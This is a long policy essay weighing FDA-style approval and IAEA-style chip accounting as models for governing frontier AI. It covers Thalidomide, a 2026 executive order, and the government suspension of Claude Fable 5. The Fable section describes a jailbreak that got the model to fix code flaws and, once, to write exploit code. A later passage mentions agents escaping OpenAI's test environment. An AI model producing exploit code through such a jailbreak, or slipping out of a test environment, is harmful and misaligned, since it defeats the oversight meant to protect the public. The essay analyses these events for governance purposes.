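Even a large trial misses rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. So the FDA collects reports of side effects after approval. It can order more trials, add warnings, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or withdraw it. Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Withdrawal is much slower when the company resists. A 2019 trial of Makena,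 a drug meant to prevent premature births, failed to confirm that it worked, but the FDA did not get it off the market until 2023.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, the government could act against a bad medicine only after it was on sale. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling the drug.

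Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began to sell in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was weak. Each time the 60-day review period was about to end, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the period. She had read that the drug could damage nerves and wanted to know what it did to a foetus. In November 1961 the German company withdrew it because doctors had linked it to severe limb defects in newborn babies. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. Only 17 cases were identified in the United States, although Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors.

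In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA didn't object. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked. This second requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but senators had been trying to pass a drug law for years and the thalidomide scandal gave them the votes.

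Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Americans escaped the worst of thalidomide because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly restarted the review period by asking for more data. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for Congress would bring back something like the 1938 default, since a developer could release its model if federal testers missed their deadline.

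### Carpenter and Ezell on what makes approval work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's methods would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before a later step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. This definition excludes a rule that only makes developers publish test results, because the regulator has no veto, and a licence that anyone can buy for a fee, because it requires no tests. It also excludes Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's plan, because a developer could release a model under either without permission.

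The two parts also strengthen each other. Companies test more because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and they use the regulator's methods because it will not accept other evidence. Drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so even a rich company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. AI developers also depend on their newest models, so they would probably have the same incentive.

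Carpenter and Ezell then list what the FDA can take for granted. The agency knows what the product is, who makes it and which harms to look for, and it can see that trials are under way. They doubt that any of this holds for AI.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. But developers and customers keep altering AI models, so results for one version may not hold for the next. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI. It can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, including how each will be tested, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This works when a device has a single task with measurable results, such as spotting tumours on a scan.

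Unapproved AI models are also more dangerous than unapproved drugs. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, but a thief can steal a model's weights even if its developer never releases it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. At that point the authority would have no model to test, but it could judge the developer's security or perhaps accept tests on smaller models, much as drug regulators accept animal tests before the first human trial.

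Carpenter and Ezell's most serious doubt is that the harms of AI are more uncertain than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have decades of data on how often and how badly. Nobody can assign probabilities to many of the harms feared from AI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers can attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they mostly try what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

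Kelsey's refusal is evidence on the other side, since she held back a drug before anyone had shown that it caused birth defects. A veto can therefore prevent a harm that nobody has identified. But the birth defects were discovered because people in other countries were taking the drug, while most Americans were not. If a developer releases a model everywhere on the same day, no country can learn from harm in another before its own people are exposed.

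Harm from an AI model may also spread beyond its users. A drug mainly harms the patient, who has usually agreed to take it on a doctor's advice, whereas an attacker can use a model against people in any country who have never used it. Strict AI rules in one country therefore protect its citizens less than strict drug rules would. Carpenter and Ezell think governments would need to align their AI rules more closely than their drug rules.

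Responsibility for AI is also divided. One company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third builds it into a product and decides how closely to monitor its users. The later companies can greatly change the risk but may lack the staff and information to test for it. In medicine, doctors control most access to approved drugs, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved ones. AI has few such professions or institutions to help a regulator, although Carpenter and Ezell think frontier training may be hard to hide because it needs so much computing power.

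The FDA also doesn't always get the tests it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, but they would begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, develop standard tests, and learn from the results. The FDA grew in roughly this way, and Europe, which long had weaker drug rules, moved towards the American ones. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this method is flawed because some disasters may leave no opportunity to learn. The two main steps in the FDA's history, in 1938 and 1962, each followed many deaths or injuries.

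### What companies would not have found out

The AI Now Institute is more hopeful about the precedent. It thinks the FDA's main achievement is the knowledge its rules produce. Drug companies used to tell the public little about their products. Now they cannot sell a drug without paying for research on it, and the FDA publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's.

After the 1962 law passed, the FDA had panels of experts review about 3,400 products that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The agency eventually judged over 1,000 of them ineffective. Before the law, their makers had little reason to run a trial that might have shown this.

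The second lesson is that regulators should test benefit as well as harm. The FDA approves many cancer drugs that make patients very ill because the disease is worse, and it could not make that decision from a list of side effects alone. The institute complains that AI policy concentrates on risk, so nobody has good evidence of the benefits that are supposed to justify AI. It wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and show that it does so, judged by benefit to society instead of profit. It concedes that this is harder for AI than for drugs, because companies selling general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test.

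Compulsory proof of benefit matters most when buyers cannot judge the product themselves. Patients often recover without treatment, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whether a pill helped. A programmer, by contrast, can see within minutes whether a model has fixed a bug. But the institute points out that AI's customers are often employers, police forces or banks, which use it on other people. An employer may be satisfied with software that wrongly rejects good applicants, because it never sees them again, so the case for FDA-style proof is strong for products like this.

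### From Hassett's remark to the June order

Washington took up the comparison because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that AI models should be proven safe before release, as the FDA requires of drugs. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played down the remark within the administration. David Sacks, who had recently left as the president's AI adviser, argued that the danger would soon come from Chinese models too, and that the government should strengthen its own systems instead of restraining American companies.

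The draft executive order that followed was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Companies could have voluntarily given the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would have used secret tests to set the threshold for which models counted. Trump was to sign the order in front of industry leaders on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow the country down. According to Görgen, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to the president. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

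Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that if the order were dropped, the government would still intervene in AI, but officials would make demands case by case and improvise under pressure when a frightening model appeared.

Trump signed a revised version, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It cuts the period of access from 90 days to a maximum of 30, counted back from the developer's planned date for sharing the model with other trusted partners. Developers may also ask whether their model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides. The text also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

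Sacks praised the order and denied that it created an "FDA for AI", since it "expressly forbids" licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He was right that it did not create one, but the licensing clause means only that this part of the order gives officials no authority to require licences. They can still use powers they have under other laws, as they did ten days later.

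Hassett's comparison would have been poor even if the tests had been compulsory. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes much of its reasoning and can be sued, while the NSA's assessments would be secret, as Görgen objects. They might protect the country, but they would add little to the public knowledge that the AI Now Institute values most in drug approval.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

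On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to defend computer systems. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

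On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

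At 5:21 p.m. the government sent a formal order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report,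 told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access itself.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that it probably rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used this power to stop particular Chinese customers from getting chips, but it had never issued such a broad order.

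On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. In a letter cited by DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable became available again on 1 July, after a 19-day absence.

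It's hard to tell how much politics had to do with it. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, and the order applied to no other company. But a business partner with money at stake in Anthropic's success raised the alarm, and the government relented once the company had made changes. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not yet as capable as Mythos. That would explain why the order applied only to Anthropic, but not why the government had let the launch go ahead three days earlier.

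Somebody close to the affair told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees and calls it the worst kind, because the government acted after release, without formal tests or a threshold anyone could have known about. The FDA usually has milder options when a problem with a drug turns up after approval, such as adding a warning or restricting prescriptions while it investigates. Anthropic's new filter was a remedy of that kind, but users got it only after losing the model completely.

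### Delayed cures

The oldest objection to drug approval is that patients die waiting for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case in a 1973 study of the 1962 law. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law. The actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, far below his prediction. He also found no signs in doctors' prescribing that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He concluded that consumers had lost on balance, by the equivalent of a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

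Later research supports part of Peltzman's argument. A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, where regulation was lighter. The American law therefore probably did real damage, but much of the fall had other causes. Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is less convincing, because the review of older products found so many that didn't work.

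Testing an AI model need not take as long as testing a drug. Most of the delay in drug approval comes from the trials, which are slow because diseases progress slowly and bodies take time to respond, whereas testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The delay for AI would depend more on whether the agency had enough staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a count of six model releases in three months, so an agency that took 90 days to review each could have had six reviews under way at once. Rules can also become more expensive over the years, as they did for reactors. Congress could limit that with fixed deadlines, which have worked fairly well at the FDA since 1992, when companies began paying fees for faster reviews.

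### Capture and political favour

Those fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs, which has led to a different complaint, that the industry has captured its regulator. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Three of the advisers resigned, and a congressional inquiry later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

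Carpenter argued in 2004 that even an honest regulator will often approve established companies' products sooner, because it knows more about them. An AI regulator would probably do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic. He and Ezell also think approval regulation works best when there are only a few firms to watch, which makes the problem worse because those firms are also the best placed to influence the regulator. Publishing the evidence is the best protection. Outsiders could criticise the Aduhelm decision effectively because they could read the data and the advisers' votes.

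The government had no approval process for Fable, so its suspension shows how officials behave without one. Critics of licensing nevertheless cite the suspension as proof that pre-approval invites political control. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company gets a letter listing the problems and can go to court.

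Even with a statute, politicians can interfere in approval decisions. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge called her decision politically motivated and reversed it in 2013. The reversal took 16 months, and an AI law would need much faster appeals.

### Speech

Some opponents argue that a model's output is speech, and that requiring a government licence for it would be censorship. American courts almost never let officials forbid a publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor had to prove that a film was unlawful and a court could quickly review the decision. An FDA for AI would instead require the developer to prove that its model is safe. If courts treated models like films, they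 would probably strike down this burden of proof, which Congress added to drug law in 1962.

Supporters reply that breaking into a computer is an action, and that the law can regulate actions even when a program carries them out in words and code. This argument is persuasive for agents but weaker for chatbots that only answer questions. The courts have not settled the matter. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. A licence would be easier to defend if it covered a specific ability, such as hacking, and did not restrict opinions.

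### A product with no single use

The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, whereas people may use a frontier model to write a poem, diagnose a rash or search a bank's software for flaws. No trial could cover every use they will think of.

About a fifth of American prescriptions are for uses that the FDA has not approved. Doctors can write them partly because some of what a trial reveals about a drug's dangers also applies when the drug is used for other diseases. An AI authority could likewise test models for dangers instead of uses, as Amodei proposes with his four risks. But it could not weigh those dangers against a specific benefit, as the FDA does with a cancer drug, so it would have to set a level of risk that no model may exceed. The result would resemble the drug law of 1938 more than that of 1962. Companies that sell the model for a particular job, such as screening patients,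 could prove its benefit later.

Drug trials compare people who receive a product with people who do not, and the same method can measure how much an AI model adds to what people could do anyway. In 2025 Anthropic gave one small group its model Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards removed, gave another group only the internet, and asked both to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The plans scored 63 per cent on average with the model and 25 per cent without it.

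A high score for a written plan to make a biological weapon doesn't show that anyone could make the weapon. Drug regulators face the same gap when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Tumour shrinkage is then a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of survival, and researchers can check it later by counting how many patients survive. Nobody can ethically test whether a plan for a biological weapon works, so an AI regulator would have to decide what score was too high without ever learning how well the scores predict an attack.

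## Uranium and AI chips: controlling the inputs

Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons controlled the ingredients, whereas drug regulators and aviation authorities examine the finished product. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps count of civilian stocks. Some researchers think governments could track AI chips in much the same way, because training a frontier model requires many thousands of them.

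### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it.
2. Each plant records what arrives and what leaves, and about once a year it measures everything it holds.
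3. Inspectors check the records and take some measurements of their own. Between visits, cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone has moved the material.
4. They calculate how much is missing by taking the opening stock, adding deliveries, and subtracting shipments and the closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg. If it measures only 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be made into a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure is higher because it allows for losses in manufacture. It may still be too high, since the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg is enough for a bomb.

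Inspectors also have to notice a loss quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, because a country could turn the plutonium into a bomb within weeks. For reactor fuel made of low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing, the goal is to detect a loss within a year.

Accounting is weakest at the largest plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without a clear discrepancy in its books. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had collected as residue inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors could not have proved that from the books alone, so the IAEA also relies on cameras and seals.

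A government can also leave a plant off its declaration. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and the world learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of material. About 140 have brought it into force. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress how much this sampling helps, because even tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium can expose secret work. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but traces from its equipment pointed to several.

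Uranium is about as common as tin, so inspectors could hardly control all of it. Material fit for weapons is rare because it is slow and difficult to make. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 6,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges running for a year. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant that can dissolve intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes take large buildings, unusual equipment and a lot of time, which makes them easier for inspectors and spies to detect.

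### The proposals to control chips

Six days after Sam Altman cited the IAEA to the US Senate, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a fuller proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them.

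This would give the new agency much more power than the IAEA has, and over stronger countries. The five recognised nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civilian plants they choose, so it mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An agency for superintelligence would have to begin with the United States and China. The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited and inspected each other's weapons are a better precedent.

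Other plans are closer to the NPT. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz reviews, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would allow powerful chips only in countries with good enough domestic rules. Hatz reports the objection that a club of advanced countries would widen the gap between its members and other countries, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

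The main technical case for using chips is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, including Belfield. The paper argues that chips are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which are easy to copy and hard to see. It gives four reasons: large numbers of chips need conspicuous buildings, sellers can refuse to supply a customer, anyone can count chips and look up their speed, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design.

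### A training run compared with a bomb's worth of plutonium

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A training run twice that size, 10²⁷ FLOP, would need roughly 130,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 100 days. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, though in practice a developer might get 40 per cent of that, or about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations over the 100 days. It also uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

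| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Share of a year's Blackwell output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 2.6 MW | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 26 MW | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 260 MW | 4% |

The shares in the last column are based on Nvidia's statement in October 2025 that it had shipped six million Blackwell processors in four quarters. Nvidia was counting two processors per chip, so it had shipped about three million chips. Output has grown since, so the true shares are smaller.

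A 260-megawatt site uses about a quarter of the output of a large reactor. It needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and Epoch AI already tracks such sites from these images and building permits. Chips in sites this large are easier to watch than plutonium, since 8 kg of plutonium metal is about the size of an orange. But a 2.6-megawatt site fits into part of an ordinary data centre, and nobody outside would notice it.

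Chips are harder to control than plutonium in other ways. They leave no radioactive traces, and satellite images can't show whether a building full of them is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They are also ordinary merchandise, and if 1 per cent of a year's three million chips went missing, the 30,000 lost would be more than twice what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 had been H100s, Nvidia's previous leading model, and one developer had collected them, they could have done about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train Grok 4.

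The same chips can also train one model after another, whereas plutonium used in one bomb can't be used in a second. Running 13,000 chips for 1,000 days provides as much computing as running 130,000 for 100 days, so an inspector would have to track how long chips run as well as how many there are. However, a developer that took 1,000 days to train a model would probably finish with an outdated one.

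### What a compute threshold catches

Several laws already use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so the rules can apply before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. The thresholds also exclude nearly all businesses and universities.

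The main weakness, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP of training today would take less than 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Under their range of 5 to 14 months per halving, that reduction would take about three to eight years.

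Efficiency has sometimes improved much faster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with 2,048 chips and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under a third of the European threshold. The reasoning model it built from V3 a month later came close to o1, then one of OpenAI's best. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, and that small models had progressed far more slowly than people assumed. If that is right, someone with a few hundred chips benefits less than the average rate of progress suggests.

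A government could lower the threshold as methods improve. But at 10²⁴ FLOP it would have to monitor anyone able to run 130 Blackwell chips for 100 days, including many universities. The threshold also misses small models built for a single dangerous purpose, such as designing proteins, and models that gain much of their ability from extra computation while they answer. A developer can also train a model with little compute by using the answers of a stronger one.

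A compute threshold works better as an early warning than as a permanent barrier. It covers the companies likely to reach a new dangerous ability first, and gives everyone else some time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap to develop. It matters a great deal whether they have several months or several years, but this is not clear from the evidence.

### Training spread over many sites

The developer in the example could also split its 130,000 chips among 100 sites, each using only 2.6 megawatts. Until recently, slow connections between the sites would have made this impractical, because the chips must repeatedly combine their updates to the model's weights during training. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, each exchange sends 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and is followed by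 an exchange, the chips spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for about 500 steps between exchanges of results. In the example, the sites would work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, losing about 3 per cent of their time. The company Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train a model with chips on three continents. That run used less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁷ FLOP, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a frontier model. Exchanging results less often can also make the training less efficient.

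A developer could hide its chips from satellites by spreading them across many sites, but it would still have to obtain 130,000 of them. A register of who owns each chip would reveal such a project even if every site were too small to notice. Inspectors would therefore probably learn more from sales records than from satellite photographs, at least while so few companies make the chips.

### How inspectors could check what chips are doing

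In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a possible procedure for detecting forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the record explained their snapshots. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of only 300 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

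That calculation assumes that every chip is on the inspectors' list. A secret warehouse of smuggled chips would escape the sample, as Iraq's secret programme escaped the IAEA's accounts. Checking roughly where chips are could help. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a request and gets the reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

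Mauricio Baker studied three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The preparation is considerable, though. Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing a company's or an army's secrets. Governments would need to set up a partial inspection system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Neither exists yet on the necessary scale, so Baker's conclusion supports starting the work but doesn't show that a treaty signed next year could be verified.

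Even then, governments may disagree about how much inspection to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. By then, the remaining disagreement was over the number of inspections on Soviet territory each year. The United States wanted about seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI treaty might similarly cover the 260-megawatt sites and leave out the small ones.

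### Objections that the nuclear model does not fit AI

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Horowitz and Kahn think chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers already move them in large numbers and China will eventually learn to make its own. AI is also useful in nearly every industry, so withholding it forgoes far more benefit than withholding plutonium. And if open-weight models slightly behind the best are good enough for most military, criminal and business uses, few countries will need a large stock of restricted chips.

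They also point out that even a crude first bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold therefore corresponds, at least roughly, to a real dividing line, but no similar line separates a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one trained with 11 × 10²⁵.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. This is probably where they differ most from supporters of chip controls. Counting chips will do little to prevent widespread misuse of fairly good models, but controls meant to stop somebody from building a superintelligence only have to cover the few largest projects, and other uses of AI can go on as before.

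In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept the comparison between chips and uranium because both are finite physical inputs. They say the United States and China together have over two-thirds of the world's computing power. But they object that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civilian and military use, while the same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine or a nerve poison. The contrast is real, but they overstate it somewhat when they describe extracting plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make more reactor fuel. To show how far private companies lead in AI, they count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built.

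One proposal is to restrain what countries do with AI rather than restrict access to it. Its precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet ships had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly tell each other about AI accidents or the start of a large training run. Such notices would be much easier to agree on than inspections, but a country planning something alarming could withhold them unless somebody was also counting its chips.

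Afina and Lewis say that AI is intangible and therefore difficult or impossible to contain. Their argument is persuasive for open-weight models but less so for training, which they note can require enormous computers. Ian Stewart also rejects the IAEA as a model in a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but he credits the agency's safeguards with giving real confidence that countries do not divert the material they declare.

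In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Gibbons points out that governments guard nuclear weapons so that nobody else can use them, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. She doubts that anyone could guard advanced models as closely, and cites the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July. Controlling chips would not solve that problem, since OpenAI had obtained its chips legally.

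### Whether nuclear control worked as well as people say

A different criticism is that the nuclear system was never as successful as its admirers believe. Afina and Lewis, by contrast, call the IAEA extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the 1980s, but still think its methods would fail for AI. An article in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval carried in Russian, makes both criticisms. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade. Only nine have it today, but the article attributes this mostly to causes other than inspections. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high, Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and Israel bombed Iraqi and Syrian facilities. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite the system.

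The correction is useful, but some of its examples are weaker than they look. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not break it. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme, which international inspectors dismantled in the 1990s.

Safeguards were also meant to alert governments, which would then have to respond. In 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors could measure the uranium but had no power to remove it, and that June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An AI agency that discovered a forbidden training run would likewise depend on governments' willingness to act. Governments would have at most 100 days to do so in the example above,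 and no government is likely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China.

CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) concludes from the history of arms control that a similar body for AI is unlikely to arrive in time. The NPT came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Washington and Beijing do not yet have a comparable understanding about AI. McNamara points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that arms control has since weakened, with several treaties collapsing in recent years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

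If nuclear methods do not suit AI, as one criticism holds, governments should look for others. The other criticism, that nuclear control was always patchy, leaves open the possibility that a patchy system for AI would be worth having, because nuclear control probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers at nine. But its patchiness also means that inspectors can't replace the pressure, alliances and domestic decisions that did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that countries should first govern AI at home, which they consider both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The United States, for example, could start counting the chips in its own data centres without a treaty.

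## Why model weights spread and reactors do not

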